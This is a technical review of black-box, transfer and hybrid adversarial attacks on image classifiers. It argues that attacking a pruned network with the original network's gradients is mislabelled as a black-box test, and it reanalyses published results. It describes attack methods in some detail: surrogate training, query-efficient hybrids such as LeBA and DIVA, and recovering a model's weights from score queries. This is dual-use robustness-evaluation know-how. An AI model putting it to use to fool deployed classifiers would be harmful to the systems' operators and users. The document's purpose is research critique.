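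The method also worked on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. With a logistic regression surrogate and 800 queries, Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of the adversarial examples and Google's misclassified 88.94%. The target doesn't need gradients, so Papernot and colleagues could also train surrogates for decision trees, though these surrogates matched the target's predictions less often.

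A surrogate's accuracy was a poor guide to how well its adversarial examples transferred. On traffic signs, examples from a surrogate with 60.12% accuracy transferred at least as well as those from two surrogates with 71.42%. Architecture seems to have mattered more. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.4, a surrogate with the same architecture as the target had a transfer rate of 75.74%, while eight others ranged from 43.48% to 65.95%. The gap of about ten percentage points between the matching architecture and the next best is a sizeable advantage for an attacker who knows the target's design, although Papernot and colleagues describe the effect of architecture as limited.

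They also attacked networks trained on FGSM examples. The table compares FGSM on the target's own gradients with FGSM on a surrogate's gradients.

| Budget in training | Budget in attack | Success with the target's gradients | Success with the surrogate's gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

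For the network trained with the smaller budget, the surrogate's gradients were much more useful for the attack than the target's own, which is a sign of gradient masking. The surrogate had no defence, so its gradients still pointed towards adversarial examples that fool both models. However, the white-box attack in this comparison took only one step, and a stronger one might have done better.

### Two attacks under one name

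Papernot's attack has black-box access in the strict sense, since everything the attacker learns about the target comes from its labels. In many later transfer attacks, the attacker downloads a trained surrogate and sends the target nothing before the final image. Both are called "transfer attacks", but a result for one is little evidence about the other. Papernot's attack requires the target to answer thousands of queries, while the later attacks require a suitable trained model to download.

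The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* distinguishes "adaptive", "non-adaptive" and "strict" attackers. The word "strict" is misleading, because a strict attacker has a large data set for training a surrogate and may find the task easier than an adaptive attacker, who has little data and must query the target for more.

Attacks that train a substitute in a similar way can still have different labels. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) calls its own method gray-box and Papernot's attack black-box. It notes that many researchers have used Papernot's attack to show that their defences work in a black-box setting.

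### Hybrid attacks

A hybrid attack uses both a surrogate and queries to the target. The surrogate can supply a starting image or a search direction, and the attacker can use the target's outputs to improve the surrogate.

Yang and colleagues added these elements to SimBA one at a time. SimBA picks the pixels to change at random, but in SimBA+ the attacker favours pixels where the surrogate's gradient is large. In SimBA++, the attacker also runs a transfer attack at the start and again every 20 iterations. This gives the search a good starting image and helps it escape when no single small change improves the result.

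Their final attack, LeBA, also trains the surrogate during the attack. Suppose the attacker changes the image by Δ and the target's confidence in the true class goes from P to P′. To a first approximation, log P′ − log P equals the dot product of Δ and the target's gradient. The attacker adjusts the surrogate's weights so that its gradient predicts the same change, up to a scaling factor, and its confidence matches the target's. The table shows the results for two ImageNet classifiers, with at most 10,000 queries per image. The averages leave out failed attacks.

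| Attack | Inception v3: success, average queries | Inception-ResNet v2: success, average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer only | 49.0%, none | 44.5%, none |
| SimBA | 97.8%, 875 | 92.0%, 1,516 |
| SimBA+ | 98.2%, 725 | 92.5%, 1,235 |
| SimBA++ | 99.2%, 296 | 95.8%, 555 |
| LeBA | 99.4%, 244 | 96.6%, 514 |
| Square Attack, no surrogate | 99.4%, 352 | 94.9%, 670 |

Most of the reduction in queries came from the transfer attacks within SimBA++, and training the surrogate helped less. A surrogate isn't always an advantage. On VGG-16, the Square Attack, which uses no surrogate, needed 142 queries and LeBA needed 146, with almost equal success rates.

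Training the surrogate also makes queries harder to count. Yang and colleagues trained a surrogate while attacking 1,000 images, then kept its weights fixed and used it to attack 1,000 new ones. Against Inception v3, the new attacks took 151 queries on average, compared with 183 for a surrogate that had not been trained on the target. That 151 average excludes the roughly 300,000 earlier queries from which the surrogate had learned about the target. Describing such a surrogate only as "pretrained" would hide where much of the attacker's information came from.

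*Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Park, Miller and McLaughlin, 2024) combines a surrogate's gradients with queries that return only labels. The attacker uses the surrogate's gradient to find a first misclassified image, then moves it back to the decision boundary by binary search. Next, the attacker computes surrogate gradients at several points between the original and the adversarial image, and follows the one that allows the smallest perturbation. When these directions stop helping, the attacker switches to HopSkipJump's method of estimating the boundary's direction from labels, but with far fewer probes.

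The surrogate helps most when the attacker can make few queries. Against a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with a surrogate of a different architecture (MobileNet-V2), the attack succeeded on 38.4% of images within 100 queries, compared with 1.2% for HopSkipJump. After 1,000 queries, the rates were 82.0% for the attack and 60.5% for HopSkipJump.

In both of these hybrids, the surrogate and the target recognise the same classes. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models*, avoided this requirement by ignoring the surrogate's final scores. Their attacker uses a representation layer, an internal layer h(x) that describes the image by its features. If J is the Jacobian of h, a small change δ to the image changes the features by about Jδ. The attacker looks for the δ of a given length that changes them most:

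maximise ‖Jδ‖ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The solution is the right singular vector of J with the largest singular value, a standard result in linear algebra. The next singular vectors give further directions, each of which changes the features in a new way. The attacker takes these directions from the surrogate, tries each in turn on the target, as in SimBA, and uses the target's scores to decide which way to go.

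Zhou and colleagues tested this with a surrogate trained on CIFAR-100 against a CIFAR-10 classifier, and with an ImageNet surrogate against a network trained on 1,000 different classes of web images. They report better success rates and fewer queries than earlier attacks, but accept that a badly matched surrogate can make an attack worse than one that estimates gradients without a surrogate. They call an attack "pure" black-box only if the attacker has nothing but the target's inputs and outputs. Papernot's attack would fit that description almost exactly, but they class it with attacks that use substitute networks.

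### RobustBlack and the effect of strong defences

Most of the targets so far had no defence or a weak one. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani and colleagues ran transfer, query-based and hybrid attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images, with an L∞ budget of four brightness levels. Their targets included an ordinary ResNet-50, an adversarially trained one, and Swin-L, one of the most robust ImageNet models available.

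In LGV, a transfer attack, the attacker continues to train a surrogate at a high learning rate and uses the different versions this produces. TREMBA and BASES are hybrids that also use queries. The TREMBA attacker trains a generator on several surrogates, then uses queries to search the generator's compressed codes. The BASES attacker uses queries to adjust the weight of each surrogate in an ensemble. All the surrogates in the table had ordinary training.

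| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGV (transfer) | 90.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| TREMBA (hybrid) | 89.6% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| BASES (hybrid) | 81.1% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| SignFlip (queries, label only) | 40% or less | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| Square Attack (queries, scores) | unclear | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| AutoAttack (white-box) | – | 43.8% | 26.0% |

The Square Attack's success rate on the ordinary ResNet-50 is unclear because the paper gives 79% both for the small budget and for one of 16 brightness levels.

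A low transfer rate is weak evidence of robustness. LGV fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on only 2.9% of images, although AutoAttack found adversarial examples for 43.8% within the same budget. Djilani and colleagues gave the transfer attacks five times as many iterations, but success against the adversarially trained network rose by at most about three percentage points.

Switching to adversarially trained surrogates raised BASES's success rate against the robust Swin-L from 1.26% to 12.55%, and that of GHOST, a transfer attack that varies the surrogate's skip connections, from 0.53% to 8.16%. Against the ordinary ResNet-50, the same change cut BASES's success rate from 81.08% to 17.94%. Djilani and colleagues measured the angles between gradients on 1,000 images and found that the gradients of robust targets matched those of robust surrogates better than those of ordinary surrogates,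 even across very different architectures.

The robust ensemble for BASES included Swin-B, a smaller network that the developers of Swin-L had defended in the same way. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a shared architecture family and training recipe rather than from robustness in general. A surrogate can also help an attacker when it resembles only part of the target. One defence combined a robust network with an ordinary one and ranked second under AutoAttack, but did worse than some much older defences against several transfer attacks. Djilani and colleagues think the ordinary network resembled the attackers' surrogates.

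According to Djilani and colleagues, BlackboxBench, a benchmark published in 2025, tests 29 query-based and 30 transfer-based attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and shows that attacks transfer better when the surrogate and target had similar training. A transfer rate therefore depends on the pair of models used. Suya and colleagues add that researchers usually give each transfer attack the same number of iterations, although an attacker is more likely to have limited time. When they limited attacks by running time instead, some completed more iterations and succeeded more often.

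### How close can a surrogate's origin be?

The table orders surrogates by how closely their origin is tied to the target. The success rates come from different data sets, budgets and attacks, so they don't show that a closer origin always gives better transfer.

| Origin of the surrogate | What it shares with the target | Measured success |
|---|---|---|
| Training on other classes or sources | General image features | Zhou and colleagues used it only with queries |
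| Training on a few similar images | The subject of the images | Li, Guo and Chen cut a face recognition service's accuracy to 15.4% |
| Training on the same data | Examples and classes | 44.3% to 68.6% in tests by Yang and colleagues |
| Training on the target's answers | The target's labels | 84.24% on MNIST in a test by Papernot and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning from the same pretrained weights | Starting weights | Not measured in these experiments |
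| Derivation from the target's weights, or the reverse | Inherited weights | Not measured in these experiments |

Calling an attack black-box is uncontroversial when the surrogate was trained on unrelated images, because such a surrogate contains nothing specific to the target. The label is also uncontroversial when the surrogate was trained on the target's outputs, provided that the paper reports the queries.

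The first disagreement is about training data. Biggio and Roli call most surrogate attacks gray-box, and an attacker who has a company's private training set clearly has inside information. But most experiments use ImageNet or CIFAR-10, and anyone can download a classifier trained on those datasets. Such an experiment needs no inside information unless it represents an attack on a target whose training data are secret.

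The dispute is more serious when the surrogate and the target share weights. The argument for still calling the attack black-box is that the attacker never sees the target's current parameters or computes its gradients. MITRE's definition, for example, requires only that the surrogate be representative of the target. If the shared weights are public, the attacker can also get them without breaking into any system.

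Those who prefer "gray-box" can reply that the target was made from these weights, whether or not they are public. Papernot's attacker must query the target to learn how it behaves, and an attacker with an ordinary surrogate relies on two separate training runs having given similar results. Shared weights let the attacker skip some of this work. A reader who sees "black-box" in a paper will probably assume that an outsider without such weights could have achieved the same result.

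The second argument is stronger, because the label is meant to tell readers what an attacker needs. The label doesn't depend on the attack's success rate. Attacks through Papernot's surrogates sometimes succeed more often than FGSM using the target's own gradients, but that doesn't make them white-box.

Targets fine-tuned from public weights are the hardest case to classify. Many products may start from the same few popular models, so an attacker who knows nothing about the target could pick the right one by luck or by trying several, and would still have only black-box access. But if a researcher always gives the attacker the exact model the target was fine-tuned from, the test assumes that the attacker knows the target's origin, and "gray-box" describes it better.

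## Is an attack built on the original network's gradients a black-box test of its pruned version?

In the disputed test, a researcher uses FGSM, PGD or a similar method to attack the original network f(x; θ), then feeds the resulting images to the pruned network f(x; M ⊙ θ′). The attack takes all its gradients from the original network and uses nothing from the pruned one.

Calling this a black-box test implies that the attacker sees no more of the pruned network than an outsider would. It also implies that the result estimates how well the network withstands outsiders, because readers will understand "black-box robustness" that way. The claim about access is easier to defend than the claim about robustness.

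### The case for calling it black-box

The main argument is that the attacker in Zhao and colleagues' work gets even less from the target than black-box access allows. The attacker can take gradients from the public model but not from any compressed version, and doesn't read the compressed version's outputs either.

The attacker can also get the original network legitimately. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023) consider the threat realistic because the architectures and trained weights of large networks such as ResNet are publicly available.

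The taxonomy of Suya and colleagues supports the black-box label too, since it counts transfer from any pretrained surrogate as black-box, whether or not the surrogate shares weights with the target. They also let a black-box attacker know something about the target's training process. A defender of the label could argue that the weights from which fine-tuning started are part of that process, like the learning rate or the number of training rounds.

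Transfer learning is a close parallel. A developer copies some or all of the weights of a "teacher" network into a "student" network and trains the student for a new task. In *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies*, Rezaei and Liu (2019) describe an attack on the student. The attacker downloads the teacher and alters a photograph of one person until the teacher's internal features for it resemble those for another person. The student then tends to confuse the two people. Rezaei and Liu say such attacks assume white-box access to the teacher and black-box access to the student.

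The same description fits the disputed test, with the original network as teacher and the pruned network as student. Shortening it to "black-box" leaves out the white-box access to the original, which is the main reason to expect the attack to work.

### Who calls this test black-box?

Some researchers describe such attacks as black-box. In *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models*, Matachana, Co and colleagues (2020) studied universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a network when added to many different images. They tested patterns made with a full network on compressed versions, and vice versa. They present these transfer tests as a way to evaluate black-box attacks by someone "in possession of a similar model".

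In their experiments, "similar" covers two relationships between the pruned and full networks. For one kind of pruning, they removed the least active neurons from the trained full network and fine-tuned the rest, so the pruned network started from the full network's trained weights. For another, they pruned filters repeatedly during training. Those networks were apparently trained separately, so they would share an architecture and training data with the full network but no trained weights. The label "black-box transfer attack" doesn't distinguish the two cases.

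Other papers use the label less consistently. *Attacking Compressed Vision Transformers* (Parekh, Shukla and Shah, 2022) describes Zhao and colleagues' work as a study of white-box and black-box attacks. But Zhao and colleagues don't call any of their scenarios black-box; they number them and state which network the attacker can use in each. Parekh and colleagues say they "transfer white box attacks" in their own pruning experiment, which removes uninformative image patches rather than weights. They use "black-box" for attacks that need no gradients, such as adding noise until the prediction changes.

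Vora and colleagues also transfer adversarial examples from original networks to pruned ones, but they describe their attacker as a relaxed version of a white-box adversary. So the same kind of test has been called both black-box and relaxed white-box.

*Learning Adversarially Robust Sparse Networks via Weight Reparameterization*, presented at AAAI in 2023, reports black-box results for pruned networks, but from a different test. Li, Qiu and colleagues ran the Square Attack directly on each pruned network, with up to 5,000 queries on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They assume that the attacker doesn't know the architecture or parameters and can only send a limited number of queries. Their main method prunes the network at round 30 of 100, so there is no finished original to attack. Their results therefore aren't a precedent for calling the disputed test black-box.

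### A linear example

A model with four inputs shows that the original's gradients can work well or badly against a pruned network. The model gives an image x the score w · x, and its prediction is correct as long as the score is positive. Adding δ to the image changes the score by w · δ. As in FGSM, the best attack with an L∞ budget of ε moves each input value by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

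Suppose the original network has w = (3, 2, −1, 1). The sign attack on it is δ = (−ε, −ε, +ε, −ε), which lowers the score by 7ε.

When magnitude pruning is the only change, it removes the two smallest weights and leaves (3, 2, 0, 0). An attack built on the original network's gradients lowers the pruned network's score by 3ε + 2ε = 5ε. No attack within the budget can lower it further, so the original's gradients are as useful as the pruned network's own. The same is true for any pruning mask on a linear model, because deleting some weights never changes the signs of the others.

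**Pruning and fine-tuning.** Now suppose fine-tuning changes the weights to (3, −1, 0, 0). The attack built on the original network still lowers the second value, but this now raises the score by ε, so the score falls by only 2ε in total. An attacker who knew the new weights would raise the second value instead and lower the score by 4ε.

The table shows what this means for an image with all four values at 0.5 and a budget of 0.3.

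| Network | Weights | Score before the attack | Score after the original's attack | Score after the best attack on this network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 2, −1, 1) | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Pruned | (3, 2, 0, 0) | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pruned and fine-tuned | (3, −1, 0, 0) | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

The fine-tuned network withstands the attack built on the original network's gradients, since the fine-tuned network's score stays positive. But an adversarial example exists within the budget, and the test does not find it.

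An attacker who sees only the pruned network's scores can find its weights with five queries. The unchanged image scores 1.0. Raising each value by 0.1 in turn gives 1.3, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0. Subtracting 1.0 from each of these scores and dividing by 0.1 gives the weights 3, −1, 0 and 0. The attacker can then lower the first value by ε and raise the second by ε, which reduces the score by the full 4ε. This is a larger reduction than an attacker with the original network's weights achieves, and it requires no access to the original network.

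How much effect the original's attack loses depends on which signs changed. Let q be the share of the pruned network's total absolute weight that comes from weights that changed sign. The original's attack then has 1 − 2q times the best possible effect. In the example, the second weight makes up one quarter of the total, so the attack loses half its effect. If q were 2%, it would lose only 4%. If q were more than half, the attack would strengthen the correct prediction.

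The change from 2 to −1 is deliberately large. Gentle fine-tuning would be more likely to flip the sign of small weights, which matter less. Real networks also have thousands of inputs and gradients that change with the image, so an attacker would learn very little from five queries.

Depth adds a complication, because pruning can reverse a gradient even without fine-tuning. Suppose an input value affects the score through two hidden units. The connections into these units have weights 1 and 0.5, and the connections out of them have weights 1 and −3. With no other processing, the slope of the score is

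1 × 1 + 0.5 × (−3) = −0.5

Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest of the four weights, 0.5, and the slope becomes 1. The remaining weights are unchanged, but the original network's attack now moves this input in the wrong direction. An attacker can therefore know every remaining weight and still get the direction wrong by using the original's gradients.

### How much of the pruned network does the attacker already have?

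If the developer doesn't fine-tune the network after pruning, its parameters are M ⊙ θ. An attacker with the original has the exact value of every surviving weight and lacks only the mask M, which may be easy to guess. If the developer used magnitude pruning with one cut-off for the whole network, that number determines the entire mask. An attacker who suspects this can prune copies of the original by 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. If the developer chose one of these levels, one of the copies is identical to the product's network. An attack built on that copy is effectively a white-box attack, even though the attacker has never accessed the product.

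Other pruning methods make it harder to infer the mask from the original network. Matachana and colleagues chose which neurons to remove by measuring their activity on a set of validation images. An attacker with similar images could estimate this mask but might not reproduce it exactly. Zhao and colleagues used dynamic network surgery, in which a deleted weight can return during retraining if it grows large enough. Because the final mask depends on the retraining, the attacker can't work it out from the original weights alone.

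Li, Qiu and colleagues tested networks pruned without fine-tuning, with up to 99% of the connections removed. But fine-tuning is much more common, and it changes the remaining weights, so the argument that the attacker already has the target's parameters holds only approximately for fine-tuned networks.

A pruned network can remain largely similar to the original after fine-tuning. Rezaei and Liu cite research showing that a student's feature extractor, the part that turns an image into internal features, stays close to the teacher's even if the developer retrains the entire student on new data. A pruned network usually keeps the original's task and training data, so fine-tuning may change it even less. Heavy pruning could make fine-tuning change the network more, because the few remaining weights have to compensate for the deleted ones.

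Zhao and colleagues distinguish this case from ordinary transfer. They first measured how well adversarial examples transferred between two networks trained from different random starting weights. They then described their compression tests as a slightly different scenario, in which "the models attacking and defending are the same, just some of them are compressed".

Many models are public, but an attacker may not have the network that a firm pruned to make its product, because the product may be several steps removed from the public model. In *A Tale of Two Models*, Hao, Awatramani and colleagues (2022) downloaded pretrained ImageNet classifiers, trained them further on 20,000 images and then pruned them. If a firm did the same, the public could download the pretrained network but not the further-trained version that the firm pruned. A test that takes gradients from the further-trained version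 gives the attacker weights that the public doesn't have.

### Weaknesses that only the pruned network has

An attack that never uses the pruned network's predictions can't adapt to what pruning has changed. In the linear example, the perturbation (−ε, +ε, −ε, +ε) lowers the fine-tuned network's score by 4ε, the most any attack can achieve, but raises the original's score by ε. An attacker who relies on the original's gradients would never choose it, because it increases the original's confidence in the correct answer.

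Hao and colleagues designed an attack called DIVA to find such inputs in real networks. The attacker has the weights of both networks and uses PGD to maximise

p_original(y) − c · p_pruned(y)

where each p is a network's confidence in the true class y. The constant c sets how much weight the attacker gives to fooling the pruned network, and is normally 1. Each step looks for a change that lowers the pruned network's confidence while keeping the original's high. The attack counts as successful only if the pruned network is wrong and the original is still right.

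DIVA succeeded on at least 97.8% of images against pruned versions of three ImageNet classifiers, with changes of up to eight brightness levels. DIVA is a white-box attack, so this result doesn't measure how easily an outsider could find such images. But it does show that an image the original network classifies correctly can have nearly identical versions that fool both networks or only one, so success on the original is a poor guide to where the pruned network fails.

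Hao and colleagues worried about a similar problem in industry. A firm may ship thousands of adapted versions of one model for different devices, so its engineers usually check suspicious inputs on the original. They could easily miss an image that fools only the version on a customer's phone. A robustness test built on the original's gradients could miss such images too.

A pruned network can also do well on the test by being different from the original, without being robust. Rezaei and Liu describe a defence for transfer learning that forces the student's feature extractor away from the teacher's during training, and they suggest that a similar change during compression might reduce the transfer of attacks. Such a network could do well on the test while having as many adversarial examples as before, because the original's gradients wouldn't lead to them.

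The attack still falls within black-box access, since many black-box attackers make no queries. The problem is calling the result a black-box test of the pruned network. An outsider who can submit an image can often see the output, and somebody who buys a device can usually try as many images as they like. Hao and colleagues think that attackers can obtain the compressed model on a device more easily than an original stored on a secure server. Where that is true, the attacker in the disputed test has the network that is harder to obtain but can't see the outputs of the one that is easier to obtain.

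A test without queries is appropriate for some attackers, such as an intruder who has only one chance to fool a security camera and no similar camera to practise on. Even then, the test is appropriate only if the intruder could plausibly have the camera's original network.

### Two different attacks on the same images

Researchers often want to know whether pruning makes a network more or less robust. If they make one set of adversarial examples using the original network's gradients and measure both networks' accuracy on it, the attack is white-box for the original but a transfer attack for the pruned network. The comparison is therefore not fair, even though both networks receive identical images.

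Three accuracies help to separate the effects:

- A is the original's accuracy on adversarial examples made with its own gradients.
- B is the pruned network's accuracy on those same examples.
- C is the pruned network's accuracy on examples made with its own gradients.

The difference that the researcher measures is

B − A = (B − C) + (C − A)

The last term, C − A, compares the two networks under the same kind of attack. B − C is the accuracy the pruned network gains only because the attacker used another network's gradients. It is usually positive, so the pruned network tends to look more robust than it is. If the two networks score the same in the test but the attack lost some strength in transfer, the pruned network is less robust than the original.

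In the linear example, an attack within the budget can lower the fine-tuned network's score to −0.2 but can't lower the original's below 0.4. Both networks score 0.4 on the shared image, so they look equally robust when tested only on that image.

The term B − C can be negative if the pruned network has gradient masking, because its own gradients may then be less useful to the attacker than the original network's. Matachana and colleagues suspect gradient masking in some of their quantised networks, which store numbers with fewer bits. A low B is then still valid evidence that the network is weak, and C can be high without the network being robust.

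The main comparison by Vora and colleagues may mix two kinds of attack, but they describe the attacker in two ways. In their threat model, the attacker doesn't know the victim's base network and trains a surrogate on the same data. In the captions of their results, they write that the adversarial examples come from the base network and are used against both the base and the pruned networks. If the captions are right, the base network faced a white-box attack and the pruned networks faced a transfer attack. If the attacker used a separate surrogate, both faced a transfer attack.

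The difference matters because Vora and colleagues conclude that pruned networks are about as robust as their base networks. If the adversarial examples come from the base network itself, similar accuracies would support only the narrower conclusion that attacks on the base network remain effective after pruning. The paper also includes a fairer comparison, in which examples made on one architecture are tested on base and pruned networks of another. This is a transfer attack on both, because neither network supplied the gradients.

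Research on transfer attacks already has a convention for avoiding this mistake. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Direction Tuning* (2023) reports an attack built on ResNet-50 and tested on six networks, including ResNet-50 itself. The paper marks the 100% success rate on ResNet-50 as a white-box result and leaves it out of the black-box average, which is 87.7% and would have been 89.8% with it included. By the same convention, a pruning study's result for the original network belongs in a separate white-box column.

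Zhao et al. and Matachana et al. distinguish the two kinds of attack. Both groups also attacked each compressed network using that network's own gradients, so readers can compare C with A as well as B with C.

### A transfer test with privileged knowledge

The disputed test is best described as a transfer test with privileged knowledge, because the attacker has white-box access to the original network but only black-box access to the pruned one. "Gray-box" is a defensible label, but "transfer from the original network" is better because it specifies what the attacker knows.

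Calling this attack a "black-box test" is misleading. The attacker has the original network's weights, which a typical outsider may lack, but can't learn from the pruned network's outputs, which an outsider can often see. The success rate could therefore be higher or lower than an outsider's, and we can't tell which from the test.

The test is well suited to a different question, which is whether known attacks on a public model still work after the model is pruned. Suppose somebody publishes a universal perturbation that fools a popular image classifier, and a firm has already sold cameras that run a pruned version of that classifier. The firm needs to know whether the perturbation works on its cameras. Matachana and colleagues point out that such patterns suit attacks on small devices, because the attacker can compute them in advance. Zhao and colleagues compare the danger to Heartbleed,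 a software flaw that forced the operators of many unrelated systems to install patches.

For this purpose, the firm should use the original's adversarial examples, because those are the ones in circulation. The most direct measure is a survival rate:

survival rate = images that fool both networks / images that fool the original

Both counts should include only images that the two networks classified correctly before the attack. Otherwise, the pruned network's ordinary mistakes would count as successful attacks.

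A high survival rate proves that the pruned network is vulnerable, because the firm has images that fool it. A low rate means only that most of these attacks no longer work, and an attacker who can query the camera may still find others.

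## What have experiments on pruned networks measured?

Researchers have attacked pruned networks since at least 2018. In most of their experiments, the attacker takes gradients from the pruned network or the original network and learns nothing from the pruned network's outputs. Distinguishing the three accuracies from the linear example makes the results easier to compare. A is the original network's accuracy under an attack on itself, B is the pruned network's accuracy on the images from that attack, and C is the pruned network's accuracy under an attack on itself.

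### An attack that uses the pruned network's answers

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness of Pruned Neural Networks*, trained a small network with three convolutional layers on MNIST and pruned it in two ways. They deleted 98% of the weights in one version and 75% of the filters in the other, starting with the smallest, and fine-tuned both. These were the smallest networks they found that were roughly as accurate as the original.

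They attacked each network with FGSM and PGD, using that network's own gradients, and then with the substitute attack by Papernot and colleagues. The substitute attack needs the target's predictions, so here the attacker does query the pruned network. The table shows the accuracies.

| Attack | Original | 98% of weights removed | 75% of filters removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.8% |
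| FGSM, ε = 0.1 (white-box) | 70.3% | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 (white-box) | 13.6% | 4.0% | 8.5% |
| PGD, ε = 0.3, 40 steps (white-box) | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Substitute attack (predictions only) | 59.6% | 59.2% | 52.6% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that both pruned networks are more vulnerable than the original to FGSM and to the black-box attack. Their results support the conclusion about FGSM. But under the black-box attack, the weight-pruned network's accuracy was only 0.4 percentage points lower than the original's, or 40 images if they used all 10,000 in the MNIST test set. Each accuracy has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so chance could easily produce this difference.

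The filter-pruned network's drop of seven points is too large to be sampling error. But training a substitute also involves chance, and the paper reports no repeated runs. It omits the substitute's architecture, the number of queries and the perturbation budget for this attack, so nobody can repeat the test exactly.

The substitute attack was also weak. Wang and colleagues trained another version of the original network on FGSM examples, and this version kept 89.2% accuracy under the substitute attack but only 0.5% under PGD. Similar accuracies under the substitute attack may therefore mean only that the attack failed to find most of the adversarial examples for every network.

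Networks trained on PGD examples are easier to compare, because no attack in the study reduces their accuracy to zero. The unpruned network had 92.5% accuracy under PGD and 96.8% under the substitute attack. Removing 65% of the filters lowered these to 75.4% and 87.5%, while removing 94% of the weights lowered them only to 90.6% and 95.6%. Filter pruning therefore did more harm than weight pruning under both the white-box attack (PGD) and the black-box attack (the substitute).

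Wang and colleagues suspect that pruned networks are less robust because they have less capacity, meaning they can represent only simpler decision boundaries. Their CIFAR-10 results suggest that the loss of robustness depends on how much of the network is pruned. Removing half the filters from a PGD-trained network left its ordinary accuracy unchanged, and its accuracy under PGD went from 47.1% to 47.8%. They ran no substitute attack on CIFAR-10, so their only black-box results are for small networks that recognise digits.

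### What shared weights add to transfer

A year later, Zhao and colleagues studied how attacks transfer between original and pruned networks. They used LeNet5, a digit classifier with 431,000 parameters, and CifarNet, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 1.3 million. After pruning, they retrained LeNet5 for 350 epochs (passes through the training data) and CifarNet for 300, which gave the surviving weights ample time to move away from their original values.

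Before testing any compressed networks, Zhao and colleagues trained two copies of each network from different random weights and attacked one copy with DeepFool. Only 7% of the adversarial examples for LeNet5 also fooled the other copy, compared with 60% for CifarNet. DeepFool looks for the nearest point across the decision boundary, so its examples lie just past the boundary of the network that supplied the gradients and can fail on a network whose boundary is slightly different. Zhao and colleagues chose DeepFool and two iterative variants of FGSM because these attacks transfer poorly, so the results are a cautious estimate of the danger.

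The 7% and 60% show what an attacker can achieve with the right architecture and training data but unrelated weights. An attacker with the original network also has the weights from which the pruned network started. Comparing the two attackers' success rates would show how much those weights help, but Zhao and colleagues give no matching percentage for pruned networks, only curves of accuracy against the share of weights left.

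They describe these curves as showing that attacks on the original network still work on lightly pruned networks. The pruned networks resist these attacks best at the "preferred density", the smallest share of weights that preserves ordinary accuracy, but even there the protection is marginal. With fewer weights, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack fall together.

The results are less clear for attacks made on a pruned network and used against the original. Zhao and colleagues write in their introduction and results that adversarial examples made on extremely sparse networks no longer fool the original, but in their conclusion that attacks from heavily pruned networks "work effectively" against it. The sentence in the conclusion is probably a mistake, because the results section refers to particular curves.

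In *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, Jordao and Pedrini (2021) removed a tenth of the filters from ResNet56, a residual network with 56 layers, and fine-tuned it for 200 epochs on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. They did the same kind of filter pruning on MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones. They then made FGSM examples on the original and pruned versions of both networks, with a budget of eight brightness levels, and tested each set of examples on all four. The table shows the accuracies, with the white-box results in bold.

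| Network tested | Gradients from ResNet56 | Gradients from pruned ResNet56 | Gradients from MobileNetV2 | Gradients from pruned MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet56 | **21.60%** | 33.91% | 70.28% | 69.69% |
| Pruned ResNet56 | 32.73% | **25.28%** | 70.25% | 70.01% |
| MobileNetV2 | 52.55% | 53.67% | **24.21%** | 28.29% |
| Pruned MobileNetV2 | 53.25% | 53.68% | 27.17% | **24.84%** |

The original ResNet56 was a far better surrogate for its pruned version than MobileNetV2 was. Its adversarial examples cut the pruned network's accuracy to 32.73%, while those from MobileNetV2 left it at 70.25%. Some of this gap may come from the shared architecture rather than the shared weights. Jordao and Pedrini could not separate the two effects because they had no second ResNet56 trained from different random weights. Zhao and colleagues had such a second copy but published no comparable figure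 for pruned networks.

### Two-thirds of an apparent gain

Jordao and Pedrini emphasise that the pruned ResNet56 looks more robust when the attack comes from the unpruned network, which they describe as an attack unaware of the pruning. They call this a test of adversarial transferability. In their results, A is 21.60%, B is 32.73% and C is 25.28%, so the difference B − A splits as follows:

11.13 = 7.45 + 3.68

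Of the pruned network's 11.13-point gain, 7.45 points arise because the attacker used another network's gradients. The other 3.68 points, about a third of the total, remain when the attacker uses each network's own gradients. For MobileNetV2, the difference is 2.96 points, of which 2.33 come from the use of another network's gradients and 0.63 remain when each network is attacked with its own.

Each network withstands the other's adversarial examples better than its own. The original ResNet56 has an accuracy of 33.91% on examples generated from the pruned network, slightly higher than the pruned network's accuracy on examples generated from the original.

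A fairer transfer test takes its adversarial examples from a third network, rather than from the original or pruned version being compared. On adversarial examples from MobileNetV2, the original and pruned ResNet56 differ by 0.03 points. On adversarial examples from ResNet56, the original and pruned MobileNetV2 differ by 0.70 points. Pruning therefore made almost no difference when neither version had supplied the gradients.

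Jordao and Pedrini's results contradict their conclusion that pruned networks "do not inherit the adversarial vulnerability" of their originals. The original ResNet56 misclassified 78.40% of its adversarial images, and the pruned network misclassified 67.27% of the same images. Between 58% and 86% of the images that fooled the original must therefore also have fooled the pruned network. This range only approximates the share of successful attacks that still worked after pruning, because the totals include images that the networks would have misclassified without an attack.

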